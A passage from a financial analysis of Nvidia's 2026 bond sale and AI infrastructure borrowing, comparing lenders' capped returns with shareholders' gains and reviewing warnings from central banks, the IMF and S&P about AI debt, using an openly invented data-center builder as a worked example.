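The first two add up to $50.3 billion, about twice the size of the bond sale. The shares bring the total to about $80.6 billion, but they are a less reliable reserve. By late July, Nvidia was temporarily restricted from selling $36.9 billion of its listed investments. Shares in other AI companies would also tend to lose value when Nvidia's own business weakened. Nvidia had another $43.4 billion in investments that aren't publicly traded, mostly stakes in private companies, and those are even harder to sell.

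Nvidia's free cash flow was $48.6 billion in the quarter to April, after capital expenditure of only $1.8 billion. At that rate it would generate $194 billion a year, and forecasts at the time of the bond sale were for more than $200 billion.

Four weeks before the bond sale, Nvidia's board added $80 billion to the company's share buyback authorization and raised the quarterly dividend from one cent a share to 25 cents. The new dividend costs about $24 billion a year, almost as much as the bond raised. Nvidia probably wouldn't have raised its dividend so much at that time if it couldn't afford its AI plans.

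### Where the money went

Money from a bond mixes with a company's other cash, so nobody can trace what the $25 billion bought. But Nvidia's cash flow statement for the quarter of the sale shows its main sources and uses of cash (Nvidia, 2026).

| Three months to 26 July 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| **Cash in** | |
| Operations | 24.1 |
| New bonds | 24.9 |
| Sales of shares in other companies | 7.2 |
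| Debt securities sold or matured, minus purchases | 2.8 |
| **Cash out** | |
| Buybacks and dividends | 25.8 |
| Purchases of stakes in other companies | 15.8 |
| Property, equipment and intangible assets | 2.7 |
| Everything else | 5.5 |
| **Increase in cash** | 9.2 |

Without the bond sale, and with everything else unchanged, Nvidia's cash would have fallen by $15.7 billion, more than the $13.2 billion it had at the start of the quarter. So the bond covered a gap. But Nvidia spent $41.6 billion on buybacks, dividends and stakes in other companies, about 15 times what it spent on property and equipment. It could have closed the gap by selling a small part of its debt securities or by buying back fewer shares.

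As of July, Nvidia had also committed $62 billion to its own computing: $29 billion for cloud services to support its research, $25 billion for data center leases that hadn't started, and $8 billion of capital expenditure. Some of that is due after 2031. Nvidia's free cash flow in the first half of its fiscal year alone was $69.9 billion, more than the full amount of these commitments.

As Nvidia sold its own bonds, it also moved its investments into safer ones. In January it held $21.7 billion of Treasuries and $15.5 billion of corporate bonds. By late July it had $45.3 billion of Treasuries, and its accounts no longer listed any corporate bonds. Jain saw Nvidia's sale as a sign that investors were moving toward corporate debt, but Nvidia's own investments had moved away from it. A company may hold Treasuries to keep money safe for bills it expects soon, so the change is weak evidence of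 how Nvidia judged other companies' credit. It does suggest that Nvidia borrowed partly to build a larger reserve.

### The best reply for Jain

Nvidia's free cash flow fell to $21.3 billion in the quarter of the bond sale, less than half the previous quarter's figure. Jain couldn't have known this in June, but it is the best evidence that the company had a use for outside money.

*Nvidia's Blockbuster Quarter Has One Ugly Loose End* (Ehsan, 2026) traced most of the drop to unpaid customer bills, which rose by more than $22 billion to $63.1 billion. The average time between shipping a product and collecting the money rose from 45 days to 60. Nvidia attributed this to longer payment terms on large orders from certain customers with investment-grade ratings. According to its quarterly filing, those terms can run from 90 days to a year.

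Letting a customer pay later is a form of lending. If a customer receives $10 billion of chips and pays a year later, Nvidia has to pay its suppliers in the meantime, from savings or borrowed money. Ehsan also gives a harmless explanation, that any company doubling its revenue will be owed more by its customers and hold more stock. Both explanations are probably true. Growth alone would have raised the total owed, but it wouldn't have made the average customer take 15 days longer to pay.

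Nvidia supported its customers in other ways. In the first half of its fiscal year, it spent $42.4 billion on stakes in other companies and $45.3 billion on buybacks and dividends, about $18 billion more in total than its free cash flow. It had also committed another $25 billion to AI model makers, firms that finance infrastructure, and other private companies. So a defender of the article could say that the customers have run short of cash and are now using Nvidia's, and that Nvidia is borrowing to replace it.

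This is partly right, but Nvidia could have paid for all the stakes and still had $27 billion of free cash flow. The half-year shortfall arose only because it also paid $45.3 billion to shareholders. To do both, Nvidia needed to borrow or draw on its savings.

Nvidia's largest promise to support a customer required no cash upfront. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an OpenAI affiliate at a planned data center campus in Ohio. If the affiliate defaults, Nvidia must cover part of the debt. In return, the site will use Nvidia's hardware almost exclusively. The guarantees take effect in stages as the developer, SB Energy, finishes each part of the campus, with the first due in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029. They end early if OpenAI itself earns a high enough credit rating.

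Anyone lending against the Ohio leases is relying partly on Nvidia's promise to pay, and actively traded Nvidia bonds of many maturities make that promise easier to value. This may help explain why Nvidia wanted a benchmark, though the company hasn't given it as a reason for the sale. If it was a reason, the bond is more closely connected to AI financing than a plan to refinance old debt would suggest.

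### What Nvidia has done since

Nvidia kept returning cash to shareholders, with $28.1 billion in the quarter to 25 October. Its board added $150 billion to the buyback authorization in September, and $227.3 billion of the total authorization was still unused.

Its obligations grew even faster. Commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July. By November they had reached $390 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), and total commitments to suppliers and customers stood at $540 billion. Most of the supply commitments are for parts that Nvidia expects to turn into products and sell, so they are less alarming than they look next to a $25 billion bond. Of the $279 billion, $92 billion was due in the two quarters from late July to the end of January. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8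 billion in the first of those quarters, and it expected about $130 billion in the second.

Nvidia risks a fall in orders while its supply commitments remain, since only some of the agreements allow it to cancel or reschedule. A company facing that risk might reasonably borrow for thirty years while lenders are keen, even if it has no immediate use for the money.

Nvidia doesn't appear to have sold another bond by early December 2026. At the end of July, it also hadn't used its $25 billion commercial paper program, which lets it borrow for short periods. If AI costs had exceeded Nvidia's cash in June, it would probably have borrowed more over the following months, particularly while paying shareholders $28.1 billion in a single quarter.

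Nvidia has instead turned to outside investors to finance its customers. In August it announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR that are meant to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time, although the parties still had to sign final agreements. Three of the six firms are on Jain's list of possible winners. The plan supports the article better than the bond does, because it would pay for infrastructure that Nvidia's customers need and may not be able to afford themselves.

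Jain's first claim, that AI has become too expensive to fund with cash alone, is therefore true of some of Nvidia's customers but not of Nvidia. The bond supports the claim only indirectly, through the investments, payment terms and guarantees that Nvidia now gives those customers. The direct evidence is in the accounts of hyperscalers such as Amazon.

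## The case for holding AI shares rather than AI bonds

The main objection to Jain's article is that it infers which investors will do well from how much money AI needs. Companies could borrow all of the $4.1 trillion that JPMorgan expects without making their lenders rich. A lender's gain is capped, so if AI turns out to be worth far more than people expect, nearly all of the extra value will go to shareholders.

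### What lenders and shareholders own

The economist Robert Merton gave this idea its standard form in 1974, in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt*. His model treats a company as a pool of assets with one debt, due on one date. On that date the shareholders can repay the debt and keep whatever is left, or hand the company to the lenders. They repay if the assets are worth more than the debt.

Suppose Northfield, the invented data center builder, owes $600 million in total.

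| Northfield's assets when the debt is due | Lenders get | Shareholders get |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| $600 million | $600 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $600 million | $400 million |
| $1.8 billion | $600 million | $1.2 billion |
| $3 billion | $600 million | $2.4 billion |

If V is the value of the assets and D is the debt, shareholders get max(V − D, 0). Lenders get the smaller of V and D, or D − max(D − V, 0). The subtracted term is the payoff of a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price. Northfield's shareholders can in effect sell the company to its lenders in exchange for cancelling the company's $600 million debt. So lending to Northfield is like buying a Treasury and selling the shareholders a put option, and the spread is what lenders charge for the option.

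Uncertainty makes this worse for lenders. If Northfield is certain to be worth $1 billion, lenders get $600 million and shareholders get $400 million. Now suppose it is equally likely to be worth $1.8 billion or $200 million. The average is still $1 billion, but the lenders' average payoff falls to $400 million and the shareholders' rises to $600 million. AI infrastructure has an unusually wide range of possible outcomes, which is a reason to prefer owning it to lending against it.

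But lenders can charge for uncertainty. If they know the odds, they will lend Northfield less in exchange for the same promise of $600 million, and at the right price neither side has the better deal. So AI bonds aren't necessarily a bad investment, but the cap on lenders' gains means they can't pay off enormously if AI succeeds, as chip shares did.

### Nvidia's bond beside Nvidia's shares

After the June sale, Nvidia owed about $33.5 billion on its bonds, while its shares were worth more than $5 trillion. Its market value could have fallen by 99% and still exceeded the debt. The option that Nvidia's lenders sold was therefore worth very little, and together they receive only about $106 million a year for it through the spread.

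Nvidia's shares rose by $7.26 to $212.45 on the day of the sale, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). That is a gain of 3.5%, slightly more than the 3.3% reported in Munene's *NVIDIA Stock Falls as $25 Billion Bond Sale Draws $85 Billion*. Munene's figure for Nvidia's market value implies about 24.4 billion shares. Shareholders therefore gained roughly $177 billion that day, which bondholders would need almost 1,700 years to earn from the spread.

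This comparison exaggerates the difference, because shareholders had about 200 times as much money at stake. For each $1,000 invested, the shares gained $35 that day, about eight years' worth of the extra $4.25 a year that the bonds pay. It was also an unusually good day. The US and Iran had just reached a peace agreement, oil prices fell, and chip shares rose broadly. Nvidia's shares fell 2.4% the next day, erasing about $123 billion of the gain.

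Bondholders can lose money quickly too. The bond due in 2056 has the largest spread, 65 basis points, or $6.50 a year on $1,000. If its yield rose by one percentage point, from 5.63% to 6.63%, its price would fall from about $1,000 to about $870. That $130 loss would equal 20 years of the spread.

Good news about Nvidia can raise the price of its 2056 bond far less than bad news can lower it. If investors came to trust Nvidia almost as much as the US government and the spread shrank to 10 basis points, the bond would rise to about $1,084. A bondholder couldn't count on much more than that, because Nvidia can redeem the bond early at a price based on a 10-basis-point spread.

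The $130 loss is a reason to avoid Nvidia's debt in particular only if it comes from the spread widening by a full percentage point, to 165 basis points, the same spread Hut 8 paid. If rising Treasury yields caused the loss, thirty-year Treasuries would lose about as much. If yields fell by a point instead, the 2056 bond would gain about $161.

### The chip trade in June

Richmond (2026) reports in *The Bond Market Is Forcing the Fed to Cut Rates* that two strategists on CNBC still favored chip shares ten days before Jain's article. James Cakmak, the chief investment officer of Clockwise Capital, called the chip trade "still very much intact" and saw little risk in it. He was more worried about private credit, the business of three of the companies Jain later recommended. Craig Johnson of Piper Sandler also liked chips, but warned that their prices had last climbed this fast in 1999 and 2000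 and that a pullback could be "rather painful".

Stock analysts expected large gains from Nvidia. Its shares closed at $210.69 on 18 June, and analysts' typical target was about $300, according to Asuncion (2026) in *NVIDIA Just Raised $25 Billion in Its Biggest Bond Deal Ever*. Reaching that target would be a gain of 42%. A buyer of Nvidia's ten-year bond would need about seven years to earn as much, even if they reinvested all the interest.

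The best evidence for the chip trade came on 24 June, when Micron, which makes memory chips that sit beside AI processors, published its results. Its revenue was $41.46 billion, against a forecast of $35.7 billion, according to the trading-education site BabyPips. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, had risen from 39% to 84.9% in a year. It expected revenue of $50 billion in the next quarter, and its shares rose 16% the following morning.

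The Nasdaq was partway through a four-day fall at the time, as investors grew nervous about the companies paying for the AI spending. Free cash flow had dropped by 47% at Alphabet and 95% at Amazon. Micron, like Nvidia, was gaining from the spending that was reducing the hyperscalers' cash flow.

Suppose a hyperscaler borrows $10 billion at 5.5% and spends it all on memory chips. Its lenders get $550 million a year in interest. At Micron's margin, the chipmaker gets $8.5 billion of gross profit as soon as it delivers the chips. Unlike the lenders, the chipmaker's shareholders don't have to wait to see whether the data center makes money. On this view, JPMorgan's $4.1 trillion forecast is a reason to buy chip shares, at least while lenders keep lending.

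In the three months to the end of June 2026, the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, rose 87.8%, the best quarter for chip shares in records going back to 1994, according to Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026). Other AI shares did much worse. The fund manager Vanguard put the chip index's return for the first half of 2026 at 93%, compared with a loss of 1% for the "Magnificent Seven", a group of big technology companies that includes Nvidia and four of the hyperscalers. The case for AI shares was therefore a case for suppliers' shares, which had already become much more expensive by June.

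### Why investors buy AI bonds anyway

Many buyers of Nvidia's bonds aren't choosing between the bonds and the shares. A life insurer that has promised its customers a fixed income for thirty years needs investments that will reliably produce that income. Nvidia's 2056 bond does this, and pays slightly more than a Treasury. If yields rise by a point and the bond falls to $870, the insurer may be no worse off, because it then needs less money set aside to meet the same promises. But if it had bought Nvidia's shares and they fell by a third, it might be unable to pay its customers.

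*Bond investors diverge on AI's rates impact*, from the trade publication Risk.net, reports that bond investors also tend to be less excited about AI than shareholders are. That makes sense, because bondholders gain nothing from a boom beyond getting their money back.

This defends AI bonds well but does little to support Jain's headline, because an insurer that buys Nvidia's bonds instead of Treasuries hasn't moved any money out of Nvidia's shares.

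Defenders of AI credit can also object that Nvidia is a poor example, since riskier borrowers pay much higher interest rates. The last column below shows the yearly default rate at which a lender would only match the return on Treasuries, if each defaulted loan returned 20 cents on the dollar.

| Debt | Spread in basis points | Extra income a year on $1,000 | Break-even default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
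| Nvidia, average of all seven parts | 42.5 | $4.25 | 0.5% |
| Hut 8's Beacon Point bond | 165 | $16.50 | 2.1% |
| An invented private loan at 9% | 453 | $45.30 | 5.7% |

Hut 8's lenders together earn about $70 million a year more than Treasuries would pay them. That is two-thirds of the extra amount Nvidia's lenders earn, on about a sixth of the money. For an investor who thinks the tenant at Beacon Point will keep paying its rent, lending to Hut 8 may be a very good deal.

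A bondholder's gain is still capped. At 9% a year, an investor needs about eight years to double their money, while the chip index nearly doubled in three months. In Merton's model, a high spread also means that the lenders have sold a valuable option and may well have to pay out on it, so risky AI debt is likely to lose value at the same time as AI shares. Nvidia's bonds would be safe for an insurer but earn little more than Treasuries, and the insurer would have to give up much of that safety to earn 9%.

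The cap on returns only partly applies to two kinds of investment. Convertible bonds like Amazon's gain value if the company's shares rise far enough, and shares in the six financial companies that Jain named can rise without limit. But a lender's profits still come from loans with capped returns, which won't become more profitable if AI does better than expected. To grow quickly, the lender has to make many more loans or collect more fees.

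### Chip shares since 18 June

Jain's article came out one trading day before the chip index reached its record of 14,634.72 on 22 June. Anyone who has kept their chip shares since then has done badly.

| Close | PHLX Semiconductor Index | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | 14,341.78 | $210.69 |
| 30 October | 10,688.80 | About $205 |
| 30 November | 9,438.71 | $152.55 |
| 4 December | 9,362.48 | About $139 |
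| Change since 18 June | −35% | −34% |

*Daily Market Roundup* (QuantBrain AI, 2026) gives the starting level of the index, and *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) gives most of the later figures. Nvidia's price on 4 December is an estimate based on its full-day fall and the midday price in *Nvidia Shares Slide 8%* (Faisal, 2026).

By 29 July, the index had fallen nearly 24% from its late-June level, while healthcare shares had risen about 9% and financial shares about 5%, according to Chase's *Top Market Takeaways* (2026). It recovered part of the loss by the end of September. In October it fell for eight trading days in a row, its longest losing streak since 2008, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Just Fell 8 Days in a Row* (2026). It fell 15.4% in October and another 11.7% in November, the first time since 2008 that it had lost more than 10%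 in two consecutive months.

According to Ehsan (2026) in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, the index's worst day was 5 November, when it lost 12.25%. It fell 6.4% on 4 December, after a report that OpenAI's revenue had been roughly flat for two months and was almost 20% below the company's target. This was bad news for chipmakers, which depend on AI companies earning enough to keep paying for data centers.

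Nvidia's fall had other causes too. At the end of October its shares were about 3% below their price on 18 June, while the index was down 25%. They then lost about a third of their value in five weeks. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, resigned in November and returned less than two weeks later (Stanciuc, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, 2026). On 4 December Nvidia delayed its quarterly filing and reported "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, and its shares fell 7.8% that day (MarketWatch, *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed*, 2026). The company was also investigating violations of its code of conduct by Huang and a former executive. Some of the loss therefore reflects the risk of holding one company's shares and is weak evidence about chips in general.

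The fall showed that Johnson's warning was right and that Cakmak was wrong to think chip shares carried little risk. It doesn't refute the argument about bonds' capped gains, because in Merton's model shareholders take the first losses as well as the largest gains. An investor's return also depends heavily on when they bought. On 4 December the chip index was still 32% higher than at the end of 2025, far more than any ordinary bond pays in a year.

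Nvidia's lenders were much better protected than its shareholders. The ten-year Treasury yield rose from 4.47% on the day of the bond sale to 5.05% on 1 December, according to 정 (2026), in *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 강세에 3일째 상승⋯나스닥 1.31% ↑*. If the spread had not changed, that rise would have cut the price of Nvidia's ten-year bond by only about 4%, before counting interest. Shareholders had lost more than $1.7 trillion since 18 June. At $139 a share, Nvidia was still worth about 100 times what it owed on its bonds, so its lenders were very likely to get their money back.

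An investor who put $1,000 into Nvidia's five-year bonds in June 2026 will have about $1,252 by June 2031, if they can reinvest the interest at the original yield. For shares bought in June to match that, their price would have to reach about $264, ignoring dividends. In June this required a gain of 4.6% a year, but from the current price of $139 it requires about 15%.

Cash and almost anything else that held its value beat chip shares over these months. Jain was right that June was a good time to sell semiconductor shares, but that doesn't show that AI bonds were the right thing to buy instead. Chip shares could still be a good purchase in December, since a new buyer pays a third less than in June and the possible gain is still uncapped. Whether that price is a bargain depends on how much of the fall reflects worse prospects for AI spending, and OpenAI's flat revenue suggests that some of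 it does.

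## The case that heavy borrowing is a warning

Two days after Jain's article, CNBC's *AI buildout gives tech investors new reasons to watch bond market* (2026) treated the same run of bond sales as a reason for technology investors to start worrying about interest rates. In it, Peter Boockvar, chief investment officer of One Point BFG Wealth Partners, said these investors were learning how it feels to own "old-economy industrial businesses". A steelmaker or an airline has to spend heavily before it earns anything, so its free cash flow swings widely and it often needs new money from lenders and shareholders. Investors had paid high prices for technology shares partly because those companies didn't have these problems.

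Boockvar gave the example of Alphabet in a separate note, *Boockvar on Datacenter Buildout*. Alphabet's capital expenditure rose from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025, while its buybacks fell from $62 billion to $46 billion. Its share sale in 2026 raised more than it spent on buybacks in either year.

Boockvar also thought technology investors now had to follow inflation and the Federal Reserve. The direct cost of higher rates is still small for the hyperscalers. If they borrowed to cover the whole $200 billion shortfall forecast for 2027, an extra percentage point of interest would cost them $2 billion a year, a tiny fraction of their operating cash flow. Higher rates can hurt their share prices more, by making distant profits worth less today.

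Becoming more like an industrial company is mainly bad for shareholders. Lenders have funded utilities and oil companies for generations, and have often done well when the borrower had a steady income and modest debts. Jay Woods of Freedom Capital Markets told CNBC that he judged the risk company by company, and didn't see Nvidia's borrowing as "that big of a red flag". To show that AI lending is dangerous, critics of the borrowing need to explain why the borrowers might fail to repay, and they have offered several reasons.

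### Short-lived chips and long-dated debt

AI chips may be out of date within a few years, but Nvidia and Meta have both sold 30-year bonds. PIMCO notes that Alphabet sold a 100-year bond in sterling.

Suppose Northfield buys $600 million of chips with a ten-year bond at 5.5% and expects the chips to last ten years too. It sets aside $60 million a year to repay the bond, on top of $33 million of interest. If the chips stop earning money after five years, Northfield has saved $300 million but still owes $600 million. It also needs new chips, and lenders may not want to finance them while it owes so much for the old ones.

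The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of July 2026 called this mismatch a potential source of fragility. But most of the debt so far had paid for data center buildings and facilities, not the chips inside them. JPMorgan estimates that chips alone may need over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years, which could make the problem bigger. Buildings can also go out of date if they can't support the newest chips.

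Nobody knows how long the chips will last. The Bank of England found mixed evidence, since customers still want older chips while supply is short, but rapid improvements could make them obsolete sooner. Chipmakers often guarantee lenders a minimum future value for the chips, according to a summary of the Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report (樊, 2026, *美联储重磅报告*). This moves the risk to the chipmakers, who would have to pay if used chips sold for less than the guaranteed value, probably while they were also selling fewer new chips.

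Long maturities do protect the borrower. Many financial crises start when lenders refuse to renew short-term loans that companies used to buy long-lived assets. A hyperscaler that has sold 30-year bonds doesn't have to repay them for decades, so its lenders bear the risk of what happens after the chips are gone. PIMCO found that investors were demanding extra yield on the longest hyperscaler bonds, where companies had borrowed most heavily.

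How long a particular chip lasts matters little to holders of ordinary Alphabet bonds, but a great deal to those who lend to a neocloud or against a single data center.

### Rent that starts after the borrowing

A developer has to borrow to build a data center but collects no rent until it is finished. If Northfield borrows $600 million and takes two years to build, it owes $66 million in interest before its tenant pays anything. Developers usually borrow enough to cover interest during the expected construction period, but each year of delay would cost Northfield another $33 million.

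Delays are a serious risk. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, described growing shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. It was also concerned about data center leases. Hyperscalers often sign long leases with exit clauses, and the public usually learns little about the terms. The BIS also saw a risk that developers would pledge the same asset to more than one lender.

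Lenders can protect themselves by insisting on a good lease. Hut 8's tenant is committed for 15 years, but Meta's first lease in Louisiana runs for only four years, so the lenders there also rely on Meta's residual value guarantee. The risk therefore varies widely between projects, and a lender who can't see the lease has no good way to judge it.

### A few customers behind many loans

Suppose a fund lends to 20 data centers, each with a 2% chance of default. If they all have different tenants whose fortunes are unrelated, the chance of five or more defaults is about 1 in 26,000. If they all rent to the same company, and only its failure would cause a default, the chance that all 20 default is 2%. The average number of defaults is the same in both cases, but a large loss is far more likely when the data centers share a tenant.

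AI lending looks more like the second fund than the number of borrowers suggests. The Bank of England pointed out that the whole supply chain depends on the investment decisions of five hyperscalers. The BIS was particularly worried about the engineering and construction firms that build data centers, because their finances are relatively weak and they would lose work if the hyperscalers cut back.

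Some of the customers also rely on money from their suppliers. In a circular deal, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI company that promises to buy its chips. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an International Monetary Fund (IMF) review of 14 such deals since 2023. Investors put in about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If the AI company got into trouble, the chipmaker would lose expected sales and the value of its stake, and the debt would be worth less too. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that Wu warned of a "triple whammy".

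The best reply is that the main customers are unusually strong. Most hyperscalers have credit ratings of AA- or higher, and a lender would sensibly prefer 20 leases with Microsoft to 20 leases with small companies. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *聯儲局調查* (2026), the Federal Reserve thought the big companies might absorb losses in a downturn that would otherwise spread through the financial system, but might also be exposed to far larger losses than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

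That reply is weaker when the rent ultimately comes from an AI developer. Nvidia's guarantee for the OpenAI affiliate in Ohio suggests that lenders didn't want to rely on OpenAI alone.

### How debt turns a poor return into a default

Suppose Northfield builds a $1 billion data center with an $850 million loan at 5.5% and owes about $47 million a year in interest. If the data center earns $90 million a year, the owners keep $43 million, a 29% return on the $150 million they put in. If it earns only $40 million, Northfield can't cover the interest and may default. An owner who had paid cash would still earn 4% a year, a low return, but would have no loan to default on.

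The BIS thinks competition makes disappointing returns more likely. If each hyperscaler believes that only a few companies will dominate AI, it will spend heavily to be one of them. But when they all do this, the total cost rises much faster than the total reward. In the BIS's model, the industry could lose money overall if AI turned out half as productive as hoped and some of the financing became unavailable. JPMorgan calculated in November 2025 that earning a 10% return on the buildout would require about $650 billion in annual revenue.

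JPMorgan responds to the worry about debt by arguing that the hyperscalers are profitable and are choosing to borrow while terms are good. The figures in LPL Financial's *AI’s New Frontier* support this, putting the hyperscalers' leverage at 0.4 to 0.7 after their bond sales, against an average of nearly 3 for investment-grade companies. Leverage here usually means debt divided by yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. A company with $60 billion of debt and $100 billion of earnings has leverage of 0.6. If its AI spending failed and its earnings halved, its leverage would rise to 1.2, still less than half the average.

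So a hyperscaler could waste a lot of money on AI and still repay its bonds. But JPMorgan's answer helps Jain less than it seems to, because terms that are good for the borrower are usually bad for the lender. The Bank of England found that spreads on US investment-grade bonds were still low by historical standards in June. If companies were borrowing because debt was cheap, June was a poor time to start lending to them. JPMorgan's answer also doesn't cover neoclouds and developers, which have no large, established business to support them.

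### Owning the same risk twice

Many investors hold bonds alongside shares because bonds often keep their value when shares fall. Farran warned in June that this protection could weaken. AI companies already dominated share indexes, and their borrowing was giving them more weight in bond indexes too. Most bond indexes weight companies by how much debt they have outstanding, so a fund that tracks one has to buy more of a hyperscaler's bonds as the hyperscaler borrows more.

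The Bank of England's July report gives these shares:

| Market | AI companies' share of the total | Share of new bonds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 shares | About half, June 2026 | Not applicable |
| US investment-grade bonds (five hyperscalers only) | 3%, end of 2025 | Over 15%, to early May |
| US high-yield bonds | 1%, end of 2025 | 41%, to June, excluding refinancing |

JPMorgan expected technology to overtake banking as the largest sector in the US investment-grade market by the end of 2026. In November the Bank of England put the hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds at about 8% for the full year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The November figure covers bonds worldwide, so it isn't necessarily a fall from 15%.

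According to the figures in the table, a fund with 60% of its money in the S&P 500 and 40% in US investment-grade bonds would have about 30% of its money in AI shares and just over 1% in hyperscalers' bonds. The fund is exposed to the same risk through both its shares and its bonds, but the bond exposure is tiny. Even if the hyperscalers grew to 15% of the bond index, their bonds would make up only 6% of the fund.

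The greater danger is that trouble at AI companies would also reduce the value of other companies' bonds. Bank of England staff examined a scenario in which investors lose faith in AI's profits, US shares fall by 45% over six quarters and corporate bond spreads widen by 350 basis points. If the yield on Northfield's ten-year bond rose by that much, its price would drop from $1,000 to about $772. A fund with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds like Northfield's would lose about 36%, before counting interest. If the fund held Treasuries instead of corporate bonds and Treasury prices didn't change, it would lose 27%.

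Shares and corporate bonds rarely fall sharply at the same time. The BIS's examples are the 2008 financial crisis and March 2020. One industry has dominated bond indexes before. Banks were the largest borrowers for years, and their shares and bonds fell together in 2008. The overlap is a good reason for an investor worried about AI to hold some Treasuries. But the Bank of England warned that government bonds might lose value too if investors decided that AI would bring less economic growth and that governments would find their debts harder to manage.

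### Railways and telecoms

The BIS compared the AI boom with the canals of the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the dotcom boom of the late 1990s. In each case a real technological breakthrough attracted more money than it could pay back, and a recession followed when investment fell. The comparison covers investment and doesn't show how much lenders lost, which depends on how much debt funded each boom.

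British railway companies in the 1840s relied mainly on shares, and Parliament generally limited their borrowing to a third of their share capital. Shareholders therefore took most of the losses. American railroads later in the century borrowed much more. After the panic of 1893, companies operating about a quarter of the country's track went into receivership, and many bondholders had to accept new bonds that paid less interest.

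The best-known telecom failure was WorldCom, which went bankrupt in July 2002 with about $41 billion of debt. Most of its bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar, in new bonds and shares. WorldCom had falsified its accounts, so it wasn't a typical borrower, but it held an investment-grade rating until two months before the bankruptcy.

The Federal Reserve made the telecom comparison in its November report. By 樊's account, it expected the pace of AI investment to overtake that of the 1990s telecom boom soon. It said the main difference was that the hyperscalers' strong cash flow had limited their need to borrow, "at least until this year". Many telecom companies borrowed to build networks for customers they hoped to gain later. Alphabet and Microsoft already earn enormous profits from advertising, software and cloud computing, and could repay their bonds even if many of their new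 data centers were half empty.

The likeness is much closer for neoclouds and developers, which borrow heavily against revenue that mostly hasn't arrived yet. Their lenders are in one way worse off than those who funded the earlier booms. Track and fiber-optic cable stayed useful for decades, so whoever took them over after a bankruptcy could wait for demand to catch up. If a lender seizes a building full of five-year-old chips, the building and its power connection may be the only things worth much. In its November 2025 report, JPMorgan raised the possibility of a repeat of the telecom bust, despite its optimism about AI borrowing.

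### What official bodies and S&P warned of

Official concern grew along with the borrowing. The Bank of England's December *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. The Bank warned that a fall in share prices could then also lead to losses on loans. A month later, a BIS bulletin, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), still described the risks to the economy and financial stability as "moderate".

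In February S&P Global Ratings warned about AI debt and the lack of transparency in private credit, according to BriefGlance's *S&P Warns of AI Debt and Private Credit Risks in 2026 Outlook* (2026). Technology companies' share of global nonfinancial corporate bonds had risen from 11.6% in 2024 to 16.7% in 2025. Four months later, Nvidia's bonds came with an expected S&P rating of AA. This is consistent with S&P's warning, which was about the whole credit market rather than one company.

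In December 2025 analysts expected the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2028 to be less than $600 billion, but by July 2026 they expected more than $1 trillion. The Bank of England said in July that the risks from AI debt were growing rapidly, although the modest amount outstanding had limited them so far. It also judged that UK banks could withstand its scenario of a 45% fall in US shares.

By October the IMF wanted governments to act. Vamvakidis and Wu called for limits on leverage in AI and private credit, including rules on how much banks can lend to those sectors. Such rules would give JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, both on Jain's list, less room to make AI loans themselves. That could send business to Apollo, Blackstone and Blue Owl, which are also on the list, unless regulators restricted them too.

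In the Federal Reserve's autumn survey, 87% of market contacts named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported. The contacts answered in September and October, before Nvidia's troubles in November. Their concerns included cyberattacks and weaker profits, so the figure overstates how many were worried about debt. Seven large technology companies had more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets, according to the same Federal Reserve report, as cited in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

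The Bank of England used stronger language in its November *Financial Stability Report*, calling AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It estimated the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at just over $4 trillion. Faisal (2026) points out in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that this total, which includes leases, purchase orders and guarantees, isn't a forecast of losses.

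None of these bodies predicted that a hyperscaler would default. Central banks and the IMF look for ways trouble could spread, so their warnings are better evidence about risks to the financial system than about whether a particular AI bond is worth buying.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested that AI companies sell fewer long-term bonds and more medium-term ones. Sebastian Mallaby, a host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, took this to mean that Bessent saw AI borrowing as a threat to the government bond market. Medium-term bonds would better match how long the chips last, but the companies would have to refinance sooner, possibly when investors had lost their enthusiasm for AI.

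## How AI lenders and their bankers fared from June to December 2026

Jain's list of possible winners includes both arrangers and lenders, which fared very differently in the second half of 2026. The hyperscalers sold more bonds than Goldman Sachs had forecast, which benefited the banks that earn a fee on each sale. Investors who had bought long-dated AI bonds in the summer were losing money by October, with small losses on Nvidia's bonds and large ones on CoreWeave's.

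### Doubts in July and August

Demand weakened within weeks of Nvidia's sale. In mid-July, Fortune (2026) reported that Wall Street was becoming less eager to fund the buildout. By then, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Oracle had sold more than $300 billion of bonds since the start of 2025.

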